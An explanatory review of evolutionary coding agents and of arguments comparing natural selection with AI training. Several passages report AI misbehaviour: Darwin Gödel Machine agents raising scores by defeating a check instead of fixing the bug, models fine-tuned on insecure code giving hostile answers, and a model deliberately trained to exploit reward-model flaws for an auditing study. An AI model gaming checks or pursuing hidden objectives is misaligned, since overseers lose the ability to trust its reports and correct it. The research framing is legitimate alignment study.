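Evolved programs can also fit the tests too closely without exploiting a bug. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) rescored evolved solutions to programming contests on the contest organisers' private tests. Two of the four systems they studied had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

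### Evolution against simple sampling

A strong language model might write good programs without an evolutionary algorithm around it. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two much simpler methods. One asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, asks for another batch, and repeats this for a few generations. Neither method uses scores to choose which programs to show the model.

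They compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI that has dozens of adjustable settings. They tested each method on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a limit of $20 of language-model use per problem. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models.

| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 2 | 2 | 5 |
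| Sequential conditioned sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, sequential sampling 2.63590 and independent sampling 2.632.

These results do not establish that the simple methods are better, because cost limited the experiment to one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and results vary between runs. The budget was also small for the hardest problems. In the 11-dimensional sphere problem, the three methods reached between 402 and 438 spheres, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. But ShinkaEvolve should have won more clearly if its elaborate parts gave a large advantage at this budget.

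Sequential sampling is also a weak form of evolution, since a program has to run successfully before it can influence later ones. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the value of selecting parents by score than against the value of building on earlier programs. When a model proposes good candidates, choosing carefully among them may add little. Random mutation depends much more on selection because most of its changes are harmful.

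Changing how a problem is set up had a larger effect than changing the search method. One task was to lower an upper bound in an uncertainty inequality, which limits how tightly a function and its frequency components can both be concentrated. With the original formulation, every method lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then changed the formulation to allow a larger class of functions and make the search easier, and every method reached 0.3482, a further drop about 20 times as large as the first.

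AlphaEvolve's results on this inequality support the same conclusion. It reached a bound of 0.3521 when it chose three coefficients for one family of polynomials. When Georgiev and colleagues had it choose the positions of up to 12 roots in another family, it reached 0.3216. People chose both formulations. Mathematicians had already announced a bound of 0.3102, using a function that may not fit either.

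The prompt is another hidden source of help. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes advice to use circles of different sizes and place larger ones near the centre, and it names software for calculating the radii. Gideoni and colleagues reproduced ShinkaEvolve's published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three runs with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge. Six runs are too few to be sure that the prompt mattered, because even if it made no difference, four successes would be split this way one time in five. Still, when systems are compared using different prompts, one may do better because of its prompt rather than its search method.

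Noise in the scores can also cancel out the benefit of selection by favouring lucky candidates. Gideoni and colleagues searched for better ways of combining several language-model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. They tested each candidate only three times during the search, and the winners' scores fell when they tested them ten times. Every automated search did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

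### What changes during a run

Pelleriti and colleagues examined whole runs instead of final scores. Their dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs by four systems using five language models. The tasks were six mathematical problems and ten from programming contests, and each run lasted 100 rounds.

They compared each new program with its parent and ancestors. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same line of descent. Deleted lines usually returned after five rounds, and the share of restored lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some of this may be useful, because a search must be able to undo bad changes, but the steady rise suggests that the systems also spend effort deleting and restoring the same lines. A model that is shown only the current program and a few others has no full record of earlier attempts, so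 it can repeat them, much as the (1+1) EA keeps retesting the same bits.

Another language model sorted the edits into nine types, and a single edit could belong to several. The most common type was changing a numerical setting, such as a step size or a number of repetitions. Other types were more likely to raise the score:

| Type of edit | Odds of raising the score, compared with other edits |
|---|---|
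| Using an outside software library | 3.58 times |
| Making the program more efficient | 1.61 times |
| Changing the program's overall structure | 1.55 times |

The first figure is the least reliable, because it comes from only 104 edits and because this was the only type of edit on which the model's labels did not agree well with a person's. The other two differences are modest but come from larger samples.

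Adjusting numbers does not require a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores already seen and uses it to choose the next setting. This is predictive optimisation, like the model that best described people in the tile game. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs with only 24 evaluations each. In 13 of the 15 cases where they made the comparison, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best. In one run, tuning raised an earlier program's score to 0.886, compared with a final best of 0.521.

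This suggests that the later rounds often do slowly and inefficiently what a conventional optimiser does well. The optimiser still needed a program with a suitable structure to start from, so this does not show that the whole run was unnecessary. On these problems, letting the language model propose structures and an optimiser set the numbers would probably be more efficient.

The lines of descent were also short, with about six steps from the starting program to the best final program on mathematical problems and about four on programming problems. Most of the 100 rounds therefore went into branches that contributed nothing to the best final program. In Avida, it took 111 steps to reach EQU in the population that researchers studied most closely. A language model can change many parts of a program at once, so it needs fewer intermediate programs that must each survive selection.

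To find out how much luck was involved, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 cases in which a run had reached a new best score and, for each one, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The replies almost never reproduced the original program, but a typical reply scored 76% as high as the original. Much of the progress therefore came from the parent program and the rest of the prompt. The remainder depended on sampling enough replies to get an unusually good one, and then keeping it.

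### Evidence that search design matters

Tanveer (2026) is more favourable to evolutionary search, arguing in *LEVI* that a better search procedure can substitute for a larger language model. His system starts by prompting for deliberately varied programs, and keeps low-scoring ones if they use a new approach. It stores programs in an archive based on MAP-Elites, sorted by features such as length or number of loops.

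A small model makes about 90% of the edits, mostly local refinements. The archive prevents near-copies of a single program from crowding out the others. At fixed intervals, or when progress stops, a larger model receives good programs from very different cells of the archive and tries to write a new one that belongs to none of their families.

LEVI got the best score on six of seven problems in computer systems research, such as scheduling database transactions. It cost $12.50 to run on transaction scheduling and $4.50 on each of the other six problems, compared with $15 to $30 per problem for the other systems. Tanveer says LEVI is 3.3 to 6.7 times cheaper. That is correct for the other six problems, but on transaction scheduling, where the comparison figure is $20, LEVI is only 1.6 times cheaper.

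These figures come from Tanveer, the developer of LEVI, who compared his own runs with the best published results of other systems. The systems used different language models, so the comparison does not show how much the archive contributed. Tanveer also reports tests with the same model and budget, in which LEVI needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than the other systems. The five other systems in the main comparison are all elaborate, so the results do not show that LEVI would beat simple sampling.

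*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched settings and budgets. This result also comes from the system's developers, but it makes equal performance across all search procedures less likely.

AlphaEvolve's results partly support LEVI's use of cheap models. On one simple problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost 15 to 30 times less per token. If the calls were similar in length, the cheap model reached the same result for a seventh to a fifteenth of the cost. On Nikodym sets, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used both models sometimes beat runs that used only the expensive one, perhaps because the weaker model added variety.

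The evidence for elaborate search and the evidence against it come mostly from different tasks, so both conclusions could be right. An archive should help most when good programs fall into several distinct families and the search can easily get stuck in one. It should help least when the way the problem is formulated sets a limit that every method soon reaches, as with the uncertainty inequality. A useful test would run LEVI and the two simple methods on the same systems problems, with the same models, prompts and budget.

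### Agents that rewrite their own code

An evolutionary system can also evolve the program that writes the changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, edit and test software. The system picks an agent from an archive and has it modify its own code. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. The language model never changes, so any improvement has to come from the surrounding program, such as better tools for editing files.

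The best agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Versions without self-modification or without the archive improved less, which suggests both contributed. In some runs, an agent raised its score by defeating a check instead of fixing the bug the check was meant to detect.

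### Reasoning models without an evolutionary loop

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, now produce new mathematics without an evolutionary algorithm. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Gideoni and colleagues' test of independent samples, because it used a reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model generally did better when it could build on earlier programs, so some kind of repeated revision seems to have helped. However, the test used problems of finding constructions, which suit evolutionary search.

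An evolutionary system of this kind can find an example but cannot prove that no better one exists. In 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one is between 593 and 868. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound by finding an arrangement with more spheres. Lowering the upper bound requires a proof that covers every possible arrangement, which a reasoning model can attempt.

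Proofs also tend to lack a useful score. An argument with one false step may need only a small repair or may be worthless, and counting its correct lines doesn't show which. A program that checks formal proofs can reject every invalid one, but if it only accepts or rejects, selection gets as little guidance as it does when searching for a single high-scoring string. A model that understands why a step failed has more information to guide its next change.

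Georgiev and colleagues combined the two approaches on Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions. Deep Think, a reasoning model from Google, proved that the construction worked and derived a formula for its size. AlphaProof then turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it themselves.

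In 2025, Deep Think could not find the best tiling for the Olympiad problem, but AlphaEvolve did. Reasoning models have improved so much since then that Deep Think's failure is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

The boundary between language models and evolutionary systems is also becoming less clear. A reasoning model that can run code may write a program, test it, abandon it and try another while answering one question. This is also variation and selection, though the model judges its own attempts as well as testing them. An evolutionary system adds a fixed evaluator and a stored population, so it can return to a program that looked unpromising when the model first wrote it. How much these additions help depends on how often such programs lead to something better and whether the evaluator measures the right thing.

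## What selection implies about the goals of what it produces

The programs that AlphaEvolve stores have no goals. Natural selection produced people, who do have goals, so some researchers look to human evolution for clues about what highly capable AI systems will want. They often describe the gap between what people want and what helps them reproduce as evolution failing to get what it wanted. That wording treats evolution as an agent with a goal, which it may not be.

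### Raising a score without representing it

When someone shakes mixed gravel in a sieve, the small stones fall through the holes, so the average size of the stones left in the sieve goes up. No part of the sieve represents that average or compares ways of raising it.

Selection can raise a score without any description of the best string, as the (1+1) EA does when it reaches the maximum of OneMax. That program contains a written fitness function, but natural selection has no equivalent. Organisms leave different numbers of offspring, and biologists work out fitness afterwards by counting them. LessWrong's *Adaptation executors* describes evolution as "just a historical-statistical macrofact about which ancestors did in fact reproduce".

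Natural selection does not reliably raise average fitness. Suppose every animal in a population can have two offspring, and each helper gives up one of them so that another animal, chosen at random, can have three more. If 90% of the animals are helpers, each animal gains an average of 2.7 offspring from others' help. Helpers then average 3.7 offspring, the rest average 4.7, and the population average is 3.8. In the next generation the share of helpers falls to 0.9 × 3.7/3.8, or 87.6%, and the population average falls to 3.75. This continues until no helpers remain and the average is 2, half of what it would be if every animal helped. More generally, when fitness depends on how common each type is, selection typically does not maximise average fitness, and it is implausible that it maximises any closely related quantity (Sarkar, *Formal Darwinism*).

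### Whether evolution is an agent

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of science at the University of Bristol, discussed this question in his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). In an interview, Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, he distinguishes four meanings of "agent":

| Kind of agent | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Doing something, as opposed to having something happen to it | A rat moving its own paw |
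| Intelligent | Sensing its surroundings and changing its behaviour in response | A thermostat |
| Rational | Choosing consistently, as if to maximise some quantity | A consumer in an economic model |
| Intentional | Mentally representing a goal and acting to achieve it | A person planning a journey |

Evolution might count as an intelligent agent in this sense, since populations change when their surroundings change. But a thermostat also counts, even though it doesn't want anything. Only an intentional agent must represent a goal, and natural selection has no part that could represent one.

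People have described evolution in intentional terms since Darwin, who wrote that natural selection is "daily and hourly scrutinizing" the world for useful variations. Darwin thought the metaphor was harmless, but Okasha disagrees because it encourages people to treat the simplest kind of selection as typical. In that kind, the best variant takes over in a fixed environment and average fitness rises to a maximum. Selection can also work very differently, as the example of the helpers shows.

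The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further than Darwin, arguing that fully understanding natural selection requires treating "Mother Nature" as having beliefs and desires. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees that a purely physical description misses real patterns in selection, but objects that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation, since she does what she "desires" to do. Beliefs help explain a chess player's moves because a false belief can lead to a bad move, but selection has no step at which a mistaken expectation could change the result.

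Okasha is more favourable to treating organisms as agents, and many biologists do so in practice. Grafen (2008) writes in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* that empirical biologists have routinely assumed since the 1970s that organisms act as if they were more or less maximising their fitness. He expresses this as the problem of finding, among all the forms and behaviours φ open to an individual, the one with the highest fitness f(φ). A biologist can state this problem without claiming that any population has solved it.

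Grafen also argues that average fitness was always the wrong quantity, because biologists are interested in what an individual could do differently. An animal in the earlier example cannot change what the others do, but it gains an offspring by not helping. Once no helpers remain, no individual could do better by changing its behaviour, even though average fitness is at its lowest. Grafen's simplest proof leaves out interactions between individuals, so the example illustrates his distinction but not his theorem.

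Interactions between relatives also change what organisms appear to maximise. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, describes the organism's goal as inclusive fitness, which counts its effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sister can raise three more, the net effect is 3 × ½ − 1 = +0.5, so selection favours helping. Birch, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, describes ants in Brazil that seal their nest from the outside each evening and die in the cold. An ant trying to survive would not do this, but the sacrifice makes sense if it protects enough relatives.

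Gardner defends describing organisms as having goals because it helps biologists make predictions. Biologists also use population models that are useful even though they falsely allow fractions of a rabbit. The goal he assigns to an organism summarizes what selection has favoured, and the organism need not represent it. Birch adds that describing an organism this way makes sense only if its behaviour is flexible. A watch has parts that serve a single purpose, but nobody explains it as an agent, because it never faces anything like a choice.

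So we can usefully treat organisms as agents, and some of them actually represent goals, but neither fact gives evolution a goal. The argument about AI doesn't depend on evolution having one. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, first objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, then restates the argument by comparing evolution to the loss function in AI training.

### Adaptation-executers

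The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote in 1992 that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", in a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. They reasoned that natural selection can only leave an organism with features that worked for its ancestors, because it has no way to adjust the organism's behaviour to suit a particular situation.

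Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the idea well known in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. His main example is taste. Sugar and fat were scarce 50,000 years ago, so people who liked them ate better and left more descendants, until everyone had the genes for liking them. A taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reinforcement circuits, and it contains no information about reproduction. Ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than any food our ancestors ate, so the same taste buds now lead people to overeat, which can make them less likely to find a partner and have children. If taste buds maximised fitness, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to prefer lettuce to cheeseburgers.

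Some adaptations are fixed responses, while others are drives that an animal satisfies by working out what to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives growing towards the light as an example of a fixed response and hunger as an example of a drive. No gene specifies opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a system, produced by optimisation, that itself searches for options that do well by some internal objective. This objective is a represented goal, and it can differ from the criterion that shaped the system. A hungry person planning dinner fits this description, but a taste bud or one of Sims's falling towers does not.

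### The argument from human evolution

With evolution's supposed wishes removed, the argument about AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured genes according to how well their carriers, and their carriers' relatives, reproduced.
2. It produced humans, who pursue food, status and love, seldom pursue reproduction as an end in itself, and use contraception.
3. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the respects that matter, because it changes the system according to results and does not directly specify what the system will want.
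4. Therefore, training a system for X need not produce a mind that wants X.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the comparison again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to support a stronger conclusion: they expect a very capable AI system to have goals that its developers did not intend. One example is enough to show that such a mismatch can happen, and the simulated agents with evolved reward functions provide one. Showing that a mismatch is likely requires a close resemblance between evolution and training, and some reason to think that the human case is typical.

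### What natural selection favoured

The first premise simplifies what selection favours. Birch gives an example, originally from the economist Arthur Robson, in which selection favours animals that have fewer offspring on average. Good and bad years are equally likely. Type A animals each have nine offspring in a good year and one in a bad year. Type B animals each have either eight or one, also with equal chances, but their outcomes are independent of each other, so some do well every year.

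Type A averages five offspring and type B only 4.5. But numbers multiply from one generation to the next, so a bad year for the whole type greatly reduces the size of every later generation. After five good years and five bad ones, type A has grown by a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000, while type B has grown by 4.5¹⁰, or about 3.4 million. Selection therefore favours type B, even though an individual trying to have as many offspring as possible should choose to be type A.

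Genes in the same organism can also gain from different outcomes. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) stop the plant from making pollen, though it still grows the parts that normally produce it. Plants inherit mitochondria only through the female line, so pollen does nothing to spread those genes. Okasha says an organism must have unity of purpose for us to treat it as an agent, and that such conflicts undermine that unity. Wilson, in his review *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, replies that people also have conflicting aims and remain agents, so unity is a matter of degree.

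These complications barely weaken the modest conclusion, because people no more aim at the long-run growth of a gene than at the number of their own children. They do make it harder to say how large the mismatch is. A developer can read a training objective in the code, but biologists have to work out what natural selection has favoured, and that varies from case to case.

### Whether humans count as a failure

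Some critics reject the second premise. There are about eight billion people, far more than before modern medicine and farming, so measured by population, humans have done extremely well. People also protect their children, compete for partners and resent rivals, much as you would expect from creatures trying to reproduce. Even contraception can help parents give a few children a better start.

Selection depends on relative fitness, though, so population size is the wrong measure. If everyone had twice as many children, the population would grow but no gene would become more common relative to its rivals. More importantly, the premise is about what people want. A man whose goal was to spread his genes would make donating to sperm banks a main ambition, and very few men do.

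Another defence is that organisms do maximise fitness, or at least the fitness they could have expected in their ancestors' environment, by executing adaptations, just as a chess computer tries to win by executing instructions. But a chess computer calculates and compares the values of possible positions, whereas a person choosing dessert does not calculate the likely number of grandchildren. Someone who decides never to have children could count as maximising fitness only under a definition so broad that no behaviour would contradict it.

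Our ancestors could not have wanted to maximise inclusive fitness, because they had no concept of it. Biologists have had the concept only since 1964, when W. D. Hamilton published it. Selection therefore had no such desire to favour. A language model, by contrast, can learn about training, rewards and its developers' intentions from the text it reads. It could come to represent the goal its developers intended, the score itself, or something else, and human evolution gives little guidance about which is more likely.

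### Which process resembles training

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, disputes the third premise. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. When developers train a network to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm, the training procedure, edits an inner one that plays the game. Human evolution also had an outer algorithm, natural selection, and an inner one, the brain, so the two cases look alike.

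But the brain keeps learning after birth. In reply to CuriousApe11 (2023), *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Byrnes argues that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, including the brain's basic structure and its rewards, and that people acquire their knowledge and most of their specific desires during life. On this view, natural selection resembles the programmers who choose a network and its reward, and childhood resembles training. Quintin Pope makes a similar objection, arguing that to understand how training shapes values, we should study how rewards shape people's values.

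In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the engineer Jacob Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution rather than to human learning. Gradient descent and evolution are both slow and need an enormous amount of experience. He compares human learning to a language model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

| | Byrnes | Buckman |
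|---|---|---|
| What corresponds to natural selection | Programmers choosing a network, a learning rule and a reward | Gradient descent |
| What corresponds to human learning | Gradient descent | Learning from the prompt |

Buckman also notes that evolution follows the gradient of fitness under certain assumptions, though the redundant modules showed that mutations must be small enough. A genome still differs from a network's weights, and Buckman points out that large models have more parameters than human DNA has information. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes. A language model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, over 20 times as much. Weights can therefore store far more detail about what a system should do, and perhaps about what goals it should have.

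Training also provides much more feedback than selection, which responds only to how many offspring each organism leaves. A language model in training gets a correction for every word or piece of a word it predicts, and developers can use this feedback to correct many specific behaviours. But feedback cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training, as with the robot that headed for the lamp.

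Even if Byrnes is right about the comparison, the modest conclusion holds. Someone who knows that heroin would feel extremely good can still decide never to try it, so people do not simply want whatever their brains reward. Byrnes says that evolution is a perfectly good example of this limited point. The stronger conclusion loses more support, because people's values are usually much closer to what rewards them than to inclusive fitness.

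Part of the disagreement is about how much of the human mind comes from learning during life. Tooby, Cosmides and the psychologist Steven Pinker give such learning a smaller role, and Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to their view. If genes specify much of the adult mind, natural selection is a better match for training. The answer may also differ between AI systems. Charlie Steiner, replying to the same question as Byrnes, suggests that evolution could become the better comparison if future systems do a lot of their learning after training.

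Other conclusions from human evolution need separate support. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also by Pope, concerns the prediction that AI capabilities will suddenly jump, as human capabilities did with the rise of civilisation. *The Selfish Machine* discusses whether AI systems would share human vices. Natural selection is so competitive that it would plausibly make alien life selfish and power-hungry too, but optimists argue that the comparison doesn't hold for systems that people design. Whether an AI system wants power is a separate question from whether it wants what its developers intended.

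### Reward and internal search

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not seek reward. Under GRPO, for example, the training program uses an answer's value to change the weights, but the model never receives that value. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the answer, which might be careful arithmetic or a habit of copying a familiar pattern. This need not make the model seek high values. Byrnes agrees that a model trained on a reward may not aim to maximise it, "or even know what R is", where R is the reward.

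This supports the modest conclusion but makes one alarming version of the stronger one less plausible. If training does not normally produce a desire for reward, we have less reason to expect an agent to seize control of whatever delivers reward. A mismatch can also be harmless or welcome. Parents who praise a child for sharing usually hope the child will come to care about other people rather than praise.

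Other critics argue that gradient descent is less likely than evolution to produce mesa-optimisers. A genome contains instructions for growing a brain, and a small change to those instructions can set up a very long computation. A neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so gradient descent has to find a computation that fits within them. The critics expect the result to be more like a thermostat, which responds to the temperature without considering alternatives, than a chess program, which searches through possible moves.

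The limit on steps matters less for current reasoning models, which can write thousands of words of reasoning and compare several plans in the text. Networks may also learn rules of thumb that make a short search effective. A network that does no searching can still pursue the wrong thing, just as a thermostat with a faulty sensor keeps a room at the wrong temperature. But it would probably be less resourceful in unfamiliar situations, and much of the concern about mismatched goals is about systems that can plan around obstacles.

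### Evidence from trained models

Experiments on AI models can test the conclusion without any comparison to evolution. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for code with insecure code and didn't warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the trained model's answers were harmful or hostile, and some included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

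The researchers also trained a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. This model learned to write the same code but showed almost none of the hostility, so what it learned depended on the apparent reason for the code as well as the code itself. Nobody could have predicted this from the history of human desires. Hostile answers don't prove that a model represents a goal, though, and the researchers chose questions likely to reveal the effect.

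Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) looked for a goal more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. To create one, they first trained a language model on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it began to exploit others that it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, along with a list of ways to do so.

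Four teams then examined the model without knowing its hidden goal. Three found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. The experiment shows that a model can pursue something very close to its own reward if training introduces the idea, which is an important qualification to Turner's argument. It does not show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers produced it deliberately.

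Such experiments deserve more weight than the comparison with evolution because they use the training method in question, and researchers can repeat them and change one condition at a time. Human evolution happened once, with no comparison group. Suppose one theory predicts a mismatch in half of all training processes and another predicts it in 90%. A mismatch in humans favours the second theory by only 1.8 to 1 (0.9/0.5), even if evolution is a perfect example of a training process. Any doubt about the third premise brings the ratio closer to 1. Nine mismatches in ten independent training experiments would favour the second theory by about 40 to 1.

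Defenders of the analogy can reply that such experiments use models less capable than the systems they worry about. A model that plans better may generalise differently from its training, so researchers would have to repeat the tests as models improve.
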